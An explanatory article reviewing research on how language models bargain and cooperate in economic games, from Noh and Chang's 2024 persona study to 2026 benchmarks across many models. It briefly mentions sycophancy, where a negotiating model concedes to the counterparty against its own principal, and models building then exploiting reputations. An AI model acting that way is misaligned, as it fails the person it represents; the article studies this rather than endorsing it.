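# Are Language Models Fair Negotiators by Default, and Can That Be Exploited?

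## What counts as fair play in a bargain, and what is a guardrail?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and firms have begun to let the models act for people as well as talk to them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites shopping assistants that complete purchases and new marketplaces where models negotiate on both sides. How a model bargains therefore matters to its principal (the person or firm it negotiates for) and to the counterparty (the human or model on the other side).

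In an early study from Dartmouth College, *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) wrote that models "may have built-in guardrails that default to fair behavior", but that a prompt can make them exploit agreeable opponents. "Fair", "guardrail" and "agreeable" each have more than one meaning here, and evidence that a term applies in one sense is often no evidence that it applies in another.

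### What there is to divide

If a seller would accept no less than 40 dollars for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 100, these limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept. In the *Glossary* of CORE Econ, a free economics textbook, the term covers only the seller's limit, and the buyer's is "willingness to pay", but writers on negotiation commonly use it for both. At a price of *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. These gains add up to 60 whatever the price, and this total gain from making a deal is called the surplus. A price of 70 divides it equally, while a price of 90 gives the seller 50 and the buyer 10. If they fail to agree, they lose the whole 60.

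Reservation prices depend on each side's alternatives. If a neighbour has already offered the seller 65 dollars for the bicycle, the seller's limit rises to 65, the surplus shrinks to 35, and the price that splits it equally rises to 82.50.

Each side also usually knows only its own limit, which makes an equal split harder to find. Suppose the seller will accept no less than 40, and the buyer can pay up to 100 but claims a limit of 80. A seller who believes the claim and wants to divide the surplus equally will propose 60, which gives the seller 20 and the buyer 40. This is exploitation, which means gaining a larger share of the surplus by using a predictable weakness in how the other side bargains. A large share alone doesn't prove exploitation, since the other side may have made a one-off mistake. Here the buyer used the seller's habit of trusting the claimed limit and splitting the surplus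 equally, so the same tactic could work again.

### Four games

Economists study these situations in small games with fixed rules. The usual benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The "self-interested prediction" for a game also assumes that the players care only about their own money and make no mistakes in working out what to do.

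In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A self-interested dictator keeps everything, but *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. When the recipient starts with the money and the dictator may take it, recipients end up with about 35.5%, against 27.5% in the ordinary version, even though the possible outcomes are the same. Wording may also matter for language models, which are typically given these games only as text.

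In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer with $100 would offer $1. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled the results of 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

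A purely selfish proposer might also offer 40%, so that figure isn't necessarily a sign of generosity. CORE Econ's *The ultimatum game* explains why. Suppose a responder thinks 50–50 is the norm and gets satisfaction worth *R*(50 − *y*) from rejecting a lower offer of *y* dollars, where *R* measures how much the breach of the norm bothers them. They will reject any offer below 50*R*/(1 + *R*), which is 25 dollars when *R* = 1 and 40 dollars when *R* = 4. A proposer who expects a responder with *R* = 4 will offer 40 dollars out of self-interest. Nobody can refuse an offer in the dictator game, so proposers there don't have this motive, which is probably part of the reason their gifts are smaller.

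An offer of 40 can be part of a Nash equilibrium. If the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less than 40, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Economists single out the one-dollar offer because a responder who cares only about money would not carry out a threat to turn down 39 dollars.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, without making any offers. In one version from *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), both earn 500 points if both cooperate and 200 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 600 and the cooperator earns 90. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both would earn more if both cooperated. Across eight sets of payoffs,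 the cooperation rate ranged from 28% to 49% among students and from 40% to 64% among online workers.

Alternating-offers bargaining comes closest to real haggling. The players take turns to propose a division until one of them accepts or the rounds run out, and delay often shrinks the sum. To find the self-interested prediction one starts at the end and works backwards, a method with the name backward induction. Take a sum that falls from 5 dollars to 2.50 and then to 1.25 over three rounds, with player A proposing in the first and third:

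- In round three A can keep practically all of the 1.25.
- In round two B therefore has to offer A 1.25 to get a yes, and keeps the other 1.25.
- In round one A needs to offer B only 1.25, and keeps 3.75.

If the sum doesn't shrink, whoever holds the last offer can in theory take nearly everything.

People do not usually play as backward induction predicts. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) ran a three-round bargaining game over $5, in which a self-interested player should open by offering $1.25. Players actually offered $2.11 on average, not far short of half, and records of which amounts they looked at on the screen mostly did not fit backward induction. Offers fell only to $1.84 when players faced a "robot" that they knew would follow the theory and to which they presumably owed no fairness. After a lesson in backward induction, offers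 fell to $1.22. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* attributes most of the gap to limited computation and some of it to fairness. Similarly, a language model that offers something near half may favour equal shares, or it may not have worked out the game.

### Four things that go by the name of fairness

The first meaning is equal division, which for the bicycle is a price of 70. For the 2024 claim, a fairness default is a tendency to propose or accept roughly equal outcomes without being told to, so it concerns only this meaning.

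Cooperation means taking an action that raises the joint total at some risk to oneself, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It does not determine how that total is divided. The seller might cooperate by admitting that delivering the bicycle would be no trouble, which makes the deal worth more to both but gives away something the seller could have charged for.

Readiness to concede is a negotiator's willingness to move under pressure. A seller who opens at $95 and settles at $45 has conceded a lot and gets only $5 of the $60 surplus. That split is very unequal, but an observer who scored only the concessions might call the seller fair, or at least nice.

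A negotiator can be honest and still bargain very hard. The seller can hold out for 95 without inventing a rival buyer. CORE Econ distinguishes substantive judgements of fairness, which concern the allocation itself, from procedural ones, which concern how the allocation came about. Equal division is a substantive standard, and honesty is a procedural one. The buyer who claimed a limit of 80 got a price that looked like an equal split, but few people would call the procedure fair.

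Models can have one of these traits without another. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and found that their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Yet the shares they demanded when bargaining with other models ranged only from 32% to 51%, and the cooperative models did not demand less. Affonso concludes that the two traits are independent. That may be a little strong, since in one type of game in the same paper, Anthropic's cooperative models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones. But a model's cooperation score is clearly a poor guide to how it bargains.

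An auction can also produce a good result without honest bids. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran auctions whose rules make it best for bidders to bid what the item is worth to them. With both models they tested, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its true value in every trial. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its bids were usually close.

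### Base models, post-training and guardrails

Developers build a language model in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and is not yet an assistant. Given the opening lines of a quarrel over the price of a bicycle, it will continue the quarrel the way such scenes usually go.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests paired with good answers, and learning from human preferences. In a common form of preference learning, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and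 programming.

A guardrail is anything a developer or a customer adds to keep a model from harmful conduct. The word covers at least four quite different things:

- Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches the model to decline certain requests, for instance for help with making a weapon.
- Character training, also a part of post-training, gives the model general dispositions such as honesty or consideration for others.
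- System-prompt rules are written instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. They leave the model itself unchanged.
- Output filters are separate programs that check what the model has written and block some of it.

Noh and Chang's use of "guardrail" is looser than any of these. In their discussion, they suggest that the models' fair and not very rational play may itself work as a guardrail by limiting how far a model would exploit people.

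Refusal training and filters seem unlikely to produce an even split directly, because asking 90 dollars for a bicycle is nothing like the conduct they normally target. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also keeps its fixed rules, or "hard constraints", for a few high-stakes behaviours and leaves the rest largely to the model's judgement. The word "safety" can mislead here too. In Anthropic's list of aims for its models, Askell and Carlsmith define "broadly safe" as not undermining human oversight of AI, which has little to do with the price of a bicycle, and put honesty under a separate heading, "broadly ethical". If a guardrail does explain generous bargaining, character training is the most likely candidate.

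Post-training also aims to make models helpful, which is separate from any guardrail. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, describes a model that is "genuinely helpful to the people it works with or on behalf of" and that avoids unsafe, unethical or deceptive acts. In an ordinary chat, the person typing is the person to help. In a negotiation, that person may be the counterparty, and a model that helps them out of habit will be helping the wrong side. Albayaydh and Zhao similarly suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the other party believes or wants, may explain why some models concede too early. Earlier research traced sycophancy partly to human raters who prefer agreeable answers.

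Training against harm and training for helpfulness could therefore lead a seller model to accept the same low price for different reasons, but the prices should differ if the buyer keeps pushing. A model that is reluctant to take advantage of the buyer has a reason to come down from 95 to 70, but no obvious reason to go lower. That would fit the idea of a guardrail, unlike the behavior of a model that is eager to please, which may keep lowering its price to 45 to satisfy the buyer.

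Perhaps neither kind of training is responsible. Base models learn from human writing, which is full of people splitting things evenly, and that alone might make them bargain fairly. The most direct test is to compare the same model before and after post-training.

### Agreeableness on either side of the table

Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits in psychology, is the tendency to be trusting, helpful and yielding. Researchers can give a model something like this trait by telling it to act out a certain character (a persona prompt) or by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

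One question is whether an agreeable party gets exploited. In their 2024 study, Noh and Chang found that the highly agreeable persona was the easiest to exploit. In the bicycle sale, the agreeable party is the seller who hears an opening bid of $45, says that sounds reasonable, and gives up $55 of the $60 surplus.

The reverse question is whether a friendly counterparty can take advantage of a model that plays fair. Here the buyer thanks the model warmly, mentions a tight month, and asks whether it could go a little below 70. If the model lowers its price, the buyer has gotten a better deal by being friendly.

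"Agreeable" also means different things in these two cases. The seller in the first is agreeable about terms, while the buyer in the second is agreeable only in manner and may not intend to give up a dollar. A persona prompt for high agreeableness tends to produce both the warm manner and the soft terms, so when such a persona does badly in an experiment, we can't tell from the result whether a warm negotiator with firm demands would do well.

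## What did the study behind the claim find?

Noh and Chang ran 1,500 negotiations between copies of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. A prompt gave each copy a persona at the high or low end of one Big Five trait: openness (curious or conventional), conscientiousness (organized or careless), extraversion (sociable or reserved), agreeableness, or neuroticism (emotionally volatile or stable). The wording of the ten personas followed standard definitions of the traits. Each persona played against all ten, including itself, both moving first and moving second, for a total of 100 pairings.

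In 1,000 of the games the two agents had to divide $100. In the other 500 they divided a stock of apples, bananas and crepes, which they valued differently. They took turns making offers, and both got nothing if they failed to agree within six rounds. The prompt told each agent to maximize its profit. It also contained a lowball sample offer of $75 for the proposer and $25 for the other side.

### What self-interest predicts

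The $100 game is alternating-offers bargaining with a sum that doesn't shrink. Assume that offers are in whole dollars, that both agents care only about money, and that an agent accepts when waiting would earn it no more. Backward induction then runs as follows:

- In round six the responder can take the offer or get nothing. It will accept $1, so the proposer keeps $99.
- In round five the other agent proposes. Its counterparty can be sure of $99 by waiting one more round, so nothing less will get a yes, and the proposer keeps $1.
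- The same reasoning applies in every earlier round. Whoever will make the last offer holds out for $99 from the start.

An agent should therefore get $99 in one seat and $1 in the other, whatever its character.

In the three-goods game, unlike in haggling over a single sum, both sides can gain from a trade. Suppose there are ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One agent values an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3, while the other values an apple at $3, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $1. If they split each good equally, each gets 5 + 10 + 15 = $30. If the first agent instead trades all its apples for all the other's crepes, and they still halve the bananas, each gets 30 + 10 = $40, from ten of the good it values most and five bananas. The equal split and the trade have these same payoffs in Noh and Chang's game.

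Both outcomes give the two sides equal amounts, so a measure of equality alone cannot distinguish them, but the first wastes a quarter of the goods' potential value. An agent that halves everything out of a habit of fairness costs its principal and the counterparty $10 each. The prediction for self-interested agents is again lopsided, with the last proposer giving up one item of the kind it values least and keeping $59 of the $60 that the whole stock is worth to it.

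### Who got what

The agents reached a deal in 64.3% of the $100 games and 89.0% of the three-goods games. The lower rate is hard to reconcile with a fairness default, because two agents that both lean toward equal shares should easily agree to split $100 evenly. Instead, 357 of the 1,000 $100 games ended with nothing for either side. Purely self-interested agents capable of backward induction would also have agreed every time, so that account doesn't explain the failures any better. The personas may have caused many of the failures, but it's impossible to tell how many without games played by agents that had no persona.

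Agreement was probably easier with three goods because an agent could concede something it valued little and the other side valued more. In the $100 game, each dollar an agent concedes reduces its payoff by a dollar. Noh and Chang also found that aggressive bargaining earned less in the more complex game.

The claim about exploitation rests on the games in which low-agreeableness and high-agreeableness agents split $100. When they made a deal, the low-agreeableness agent took $67 on average if it moved first and $59 if it moved second. This advantage is clear but small compared with the prediction of $99 in one seat and $1 in the other. The seat hardly seems to have mattered, which suggests that the agents were not reasoning back from the last round. The $67 also lies between an even split and the $75 in the prompt's sample offer, so the sample may have raised demands.

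Each pairing played only ten games in a given order, or five with the three goods, and these averages leave out the games without a deal. A couple of unusual games could account for much of the gap between $67 and $59. They would not erase the advantage altogether, since it appeared in both seats, but its exact size is unreliable.

This also may not have been exploitation in the strict sense. An agent with a disagreeable persona may press everyone equally hard, and some counterparties give way sooner than others. Evidence of exploitation would be the agent asking for more once it noticed that its opponent was soft.

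### Why the agreeable agents still earned more

Averaged over all games, agreeable agents earned more than disagreeable ones, because a failed negotiation pays nothing and disagreeable agents fail more often. Suppose, using made-up rates of agreement, that a disagreeable agent gets $63 from each deal but reaches a deal in half its games, while an agreeable one gets $45 and reaches a deal in nine out of ten. The disagreeable agent then averages $31.50 a game and the agreeable one $40.50.

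This reversal cannot happen in the match between the agreeable and disagreeable agents. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, and if they agree, the disagreeable agent gets more on average, so it finishes ahead over the whole series. The agreeable agents must have made up the difference against other personas. Whether agreeableness is a handicap therefore depends on what the principal wants. A somewhat soft negotiator may be the better choice for a firm that will make hundreds of deals and loses money whenever one falls through. It is riskier for somebody selling one house to one hard-nosed buyer, particularly if other buyers are waiting.

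In *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, Huang and Hadfi (2024) found a similar pattern. They ran 1,499 price negotiations with GPT-4 over goods from real online listings, gave each agent a random mix of all five personality traits, and correlated each trait with the results on a scale from −1 to 1. More agreeable sellers got worse prices (−0.26), while more agreeable buyers got only slightly worse ones (−0.06). Both closed slightly more deals (0.05 for sellers and 0.07 for buyers).

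Huang and Hadfi described the agreeable end of the scale with adjectives such as "trustful", "moral" and "generous", and the other end with adjectives such as "distrustful", "immoral" and "stingy". Telling a seller that it is generous is close to telling it to lower the price, so a finding that agreeable personas concede more partly shows that models follow instructions.

Noh and Chang also analyzed all ten personas together. They used gradient-boosted regression, which predicts an outcome with many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then used a method based on Shapley values to divide the credit for each prediction among the inputs. High openness, high conscientiousness and high neuroticism were associated with fair tendencies. Low agreeableness and low openness were associated with "rational" tendencies, meaning play closer to what game theory predicts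 for self-interested players. Low conscientiousness was associated with toxic language.

Noh and Chang's summary does not include high agreeableness in the fair group. When an agent yields until it has $33, neither side has divided the money equally. A yielding negotiator behaves like a fair one only if the other side asks for no more than half.

### From refused offers to guardrails

Noh and Chang use the last round to link these results to guardrails. Refusing an offer in that round earns nothing, so an agent that follows its instruction to maximize profit should accept anything above zero. Yet only 66 of the 130 three-goods games that reached the last round ended in a deal. (The other 64 exceed the 55 failures that an 89.0% agreement rate implies for 500 games, so the two figures must have been counted somewhat differently.) In their discussion, they treat these refusals as an "innate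 guardrail", meaning that the models seem to turn down bad terms even when doing so lowers their profit.

A refusal has at least three possible explanations. The responder may refuse because the division is unequal, as people in ultimatum games often do. It may refuse to punish the counterparty for five rounds of greed, which is closer to spite. Or it may have reasoned badly, for instance by losing track of the rounds and waiting for a counteroffer that could not come.

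We can't tell from the refusals alone which of these explanations is right, but two checks would help. If agents also turned down final offers of half or more, fairness would be an unlikely reason. If they accepted a poor division from a random draw but refused the same division from a greedy opponent, their motive would look more like punishment than a dislike of unequal shares.

Poor reasoning is a plausible explanation, given the model's generation. In the three-goods game, an agent had to add up the value of a mixed bundle, compare it with zero and remember which round it was in. *STRIDE* (2024), a system from the same month, gave its language model separate tools for bargaining games of this kind, including one that computed each backward step. Its designers evidently thought the model needed the help. People often depart from backward induction too, and *Bounded rationality for relaxing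 best response and mutual consistency* (2021) points out that this can be rational when they don't expect the other side to follow the theory.

The refusals don't show that GPT-4 Turbo cared about fairness more than people, who turned down 16% of offers in the pooled ultimatum experiments. Unlike an ordinary ultimatum game, a game reached the last round only after the two agents had failed to agree five times. Stubborn pairs and extreme demands must therefore have been overrepresented among the games that got that far.

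Even if a sense of fairness caused every refusal, "guardrail" would be a strange name for it, because a guardrail keeps a model from harming somebody else. An agent that refuses a bad last offer is resisting its opponent, and both lose money. Restraint toward others would show in what the models proposed when they had the stronger position, not in what they rejected. The low-agreeableness agents' $67 and $59 are some evidence of such restraint, since in theory they could have demanded far more in one of the roles. But a negotiator that expects half of its harsh last offers to fail has a selfish reason to ask for less, as does a human proposer who fears rejection.

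### The missing comparisons

All 1,500 games used personas, so the study did not measure the model's default behavior, which is how it negotiates without one. The average over all ten personas might come close to that default if opposite personas cancel out. A later paper, *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026), provides some support for this. In its price negotiations, the newer model GPT-4o reached a deal 37% of the time with no persona, 1% with a low-agreeableness persona and 71% with a high-agreeableness one, so the model without a persona was about midway. But these rates don't measure how equally the agents divided the money. The midpoint also depends on how the personas are worded. A milder version of the low-agreeableness persona, without words such as "unkind" and "selfish", raised the rate from 1% to 16%.

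*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) prints some of the reasoning that models produced in a game of dividing money. In one excerpt, GPT-4 Turbo without a persona accepted an offer of half. Its reasoning described the offer as "very generous" and a significantly better one as unlikely, especially since by the fourth move it would have to accept or reject with no chance to bargain further, and none of these reasons concerned fairness.

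That is quite good strategic reasoning. If the counterparty will make the last offer, backward induction leaves the responder with almost nothing, so half is a good result. An observer who saw only the outcome would have recorded an equal split and perhaps inferred that the model was fair by default. In another game from the same study, a copy told to be "cunning" answered an offer of $50 with insults and a demand for $70, and ended up with $65. These are single transcripts, so they can't show how often either thing happens, but the first does show that an equal split can come from self-interest.

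Noh and Chang told the agents to maximize profit, which makes any sign of fairness more impressive, because the agents moved toward equal shares despite that instruction. But the instruction also means that the study didn't observe the models' default behavior, and the $75 sample gave the agents a hint about what a normal offer looks like. A model asked only to "divide this money" might have been fairer, or it might have reasoned less about the game and split the sum out of habit.

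The study's design could not have shown what causes the fairness. Noh and Chang didn't run a base model to compare with the post-trained one, and they didn't remove or weaken any guardrails. Human writing full of even splits, training for helpfulness, or simple miscalculation could each have produced the same games. In their abstract, they rightly say only that models "may have" built-in guardrails, but that caution is easily lost when others repeat the claim.

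### What "jail broken" and "agreeable" mean in the claim

Noh and Chang put "jail broken" in quotation marks, and their games didn't involve jailbreaking in the usual sense of getting a model past its refusal training. Their whole procedure was a persona prompt that described a disagreeable character. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4 Turbo had no rule against asking for $67 out of $100, and it played the character it was given. The result is still useful to anyone who deploys such a model, because it shows that a sentence or two of description can change how the money is divided.

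In the claim, the agreeable party is the victim and accepts $33 or $41. None of the ten personas combined a warm manner with firm demands, so the study did not directly test the reverse case, in which a friendly counterparty exploits a fair model.

The study also had no human participants. Its "agreeable opponents" were all copies of GPT-4 Turbo acting out a description, and agreeable people may behave quite differently. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared disputes between people with disputes between models. Higher agreeableness predicted lower scores for every model in the comparison, but no personality trait predicted lower scores for the people. If that holds more widely, games between model personas overstate how much people lose by being agreeable.

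### Later versions and repeats

Noh and Chang posted the paper on May 8, 2024 and revised it the next day. They do not appear to have published a later version, and nobody seems to have rerun their games. Huang and Hadfi's independent study found the same main pattern (more deals, worse terms), which is encouraging, but it is not a replication because it used a different game, prompt and way of assigning traits. It also provides no evidence about guardrails, because all its agents had personas too.

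Two other studies partly resemble Noh and Chang's. In *Bridging Human Decision-Making and AI*, Kang and Yairi also used personality prompts in two-party bargaining over several issues, and they report that the agents used strategies similar to those of people. *Mimicking Human Emotions* tested four models, including an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, in a buying and selling game with seven conditions, among them "selfish", "cooperative" and a control. Aggressive and selfish personas did better than cooperative ones. So personas have changed how models bargain in several setups, but these studies do not advance Noh and Chang's guardrail explanation.

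An exact rerun may no longer be possible. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about models the company planned to shut down in 2026, a user reports that two early preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo are already gone and that the name "gpt-4-turbo" is also on the shutdown list. Anyone testing the claim now will probably have to use newer models, and can add the missing control by giving some of them no persona.

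## Do today's models play fair when nobody tells them to?

Several studies from 2026 tested newer models without personas, the comparison missing from Noh and Chang's games. They found no single default. Some models offer half of a sum almost every time, others keep nearly all of it, and a few give most of it away. The same model can look fair in one game and selfish in another.

Some of the early evidence for cooperative models comes from *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023), which tested models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on short written scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, the dictator game and similar games. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones more often chose actions that could be seen as cooperative, while size made little difference in the other models. This tendency did not persist in all of OpenAI's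 later models.

### Cooperation from 1.5% to 71.5%

Affonso's April 2026 study covers the most models and games, with 51,906 trials. The prompts describe the payoffs in words and name the options with neutral letters such as J and F, so the word "cooperate" can't influence the choice. The letters and their order vary at random. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that reversing the order of two actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

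Affonso's models had no system prompt and knew how many rounds they would play. All of them played against fixed opponents, simple programs that each follow one rule. "Tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. "Grim trigger" cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. Since every model faces the same programs, differences in play should come from the models. Sixteen mostly small, cheap models also played one another, with five trials for each pairing and game. The nine larger models played only the programs, with one trial each.

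Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 across ten games, including the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which each player can pay into a pot that benefits everyone. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which is far from both extremes. The comparison is loose because the models mostly played ten rounds rather than one.

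| Model | All rounds | First round | Last round | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 89.7% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Even Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever cooperates with an opponent that has just defected, so its average cooperation rate depends on how often its opponents cooperate. This complicates comparisons between models, because the design didn't give them equally cooperative opponents. In the rounds where Affonso measured this response, the opponents of Claude Opus 4.6 had just cooperated 72% of the time, compared with 50% for those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two models' overall cooperation rates (71.5%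 and 39.8%). It can't explain the behavior of GPT-5 Nano, which defected almost every time even after its opponent had cooperated.

Cooperation rates also change sharply from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. A firm that tested GPT-4o Mini and then upgraded to GPT-5 Mini would therefore be using a model that cooperates far less often. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. Neither trend holds across all of the company's models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated only 35.7% of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro.

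The centipede game gives the same impression. Two players take turns, and each turn a player either takes the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that on most of its turns, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano almost always took the larger part, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 always passed in one version of the game.

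The last round of a repeated game is especially informative because players can't be punished afterward for defecting or earn useful goodwill by cooperating. People still cooperate in that round 10% to 20% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 56.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while Gemini builds a reputation and then exploits it. But Affonso concedes that the Claude models may simply not apply backward induction, and GPT-4 Turbo's refused offers are ambiguous in the same way. The tenth round is the closest match to selling a bicycle to a stranger, since there will be no second sale. Judged by that round alone, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 look about as selfish as GPT-5 Nano.

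### Offers from 7.5% to 68%

The simplest measure of equal division is the share a proposer offers in the ultimatum game. The Anthropic models Affonso tested offered 40% to 50%, close to the human average of 40%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

Other studies found a wider range. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports how six models divided sums from $10 to $10,000, given very plain prompts and no persona. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Bin Tareaf's twelve open-weight models, which had at most 32 billion parameters, made average offers of 20% to 60%. Only one model's offers were, on average, within five percentage points of the human mean.

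Araujo and Uhlig also varied whom the model was playing for. In some prompts the model divided its own money, and in others a user asked how much of their money to offer. With $10 at stake and another AI as the responder, Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B offered nearly everything when the money was its own, but advised a user to offer only about 10%. The near-total offer may not show much generosity, because a model has no use for ten dollars, but the gap shows that a model's behavior on its own behalf can be a very poor guide to what it would do for a client.

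Low offers aren't necessarily good for the client either. GPT-5 mini advised a user with $10 to split with another person to offer about 3.5%, or 35 cents. Many people would refuse that, leaving the user with nothing.

The highest offers don't prove a taste for fairness either, since giving away 68% is as unequal as keeping 68%. In the February version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training for politeness may have gone too far. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they instead report that the "altruistic" offers reflect the risk of refusal. If so, some of these models give away most of the money because they badly overestimate how much they must offer for the other side to accept.

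Comparing a model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games helps separate generosity from attempts to avoid refusal. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models this way, using instructions from an experiment in villages in northeast India. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other side could refuse, as people do, so at least part of their ultimatum offers looks strategic. DeepSeek-R1 was the extreme case, giving almost nothing as a dictator and most often offering one rupee in the ultimatum game.

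The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more when the recipient had no say. Polachek and colleagues think it more likely that these models failed to grasp the difference between the games than that they favor the powerless. Four of the ten models consistently made higher ultimatum offers than the villagers, two consistently made lower ones, and for the other four the comparison depended on the sum. The prompt wasn't neutral, because the original experimenters had worded the instructions to draw out low offers, but people and models received nearly the same text.

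Responders' behavior is even harder to interpret. Bin Tareaf showed models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused practically all of them, including equal splits, so a dislike of unequal shares can't be the main reason. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have guaranteed it 40. These are small models, and stronger ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. Still, the results show that a refusal rate can look like a moral attitude when the model is only failing to follow the payoffs.

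### Why cooperation doesn't predict demands

The rules of the Nash demand game, one of Affonso's bargaining games, help explain why the cooperative models didn't demand less than the others. Both players name a share of 100 tokens at the same time. They each get what they asked for if the demands total 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

Asking for more than half in the demand game doesn't benefit a player as reliably as defecting does in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who asks for 70 will probably get nothing, because the other side is likely to ask for about 50. A purely selfish model that understands both games would therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma but ask for about half in the demand game.

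Demands below half need not be generous either. A player might ask for 40, ten tokens less than half, to reduce the risk of a clash. If both players do this, they get equal amounts but leave 20 tokens unclaimed.

Bin Tareaf's results suggest the same, though the study wasn't designed to test this. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but offered exactly half in the ultimatum game, while the larger Qwen3-8B always cooperated but offered 22%. Across the twelve models, the correlation between cooperation and offers works out at about −0.2, which is close to no relationship for so few models.

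The evidence that the two traits are independent is incomplete, however. Affonso's comparison of demands covers only the sixteen mostly cheap models that played one another, so it leaves out the larger Claude models that cooperated most. GPT-5 mini is selfish on both measures, cooperating 6.3% of the time in Affonso's study and offering 7.5% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's. Behavior may also carry over better between similar games than between dissimilar ones. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used 15 standard preference tests to estimate what models value. These estimates did not consistently predict play in three social dilemmas, but estimates from one dilemma did help to predict play in the others. All the agents had personas, so this is evidence about how well results carry over from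 one test to another, not about default behavior.

Anyone who claims that models have a general fairness default would therefore need to test each meaning of fairness separately.

### Equal shares with nothing to gain

The best evidence that recent models tend toward equal shares comes from a group game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026). Six copies of a model start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round, and the measure of fairness is how closely a player keeps to it.

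The group does better by paying only when the risk, *p*, is above one half. If every player pays 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − *p*), which is 36 units at a risk of 10% and 4 units at a risk of 90%.

Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk above zero. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid exactly 2 units in every round in 99.7% of cases. When the risk was zero, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B still paid about 20 units each, Grok 4.20 paid 37, and only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing.

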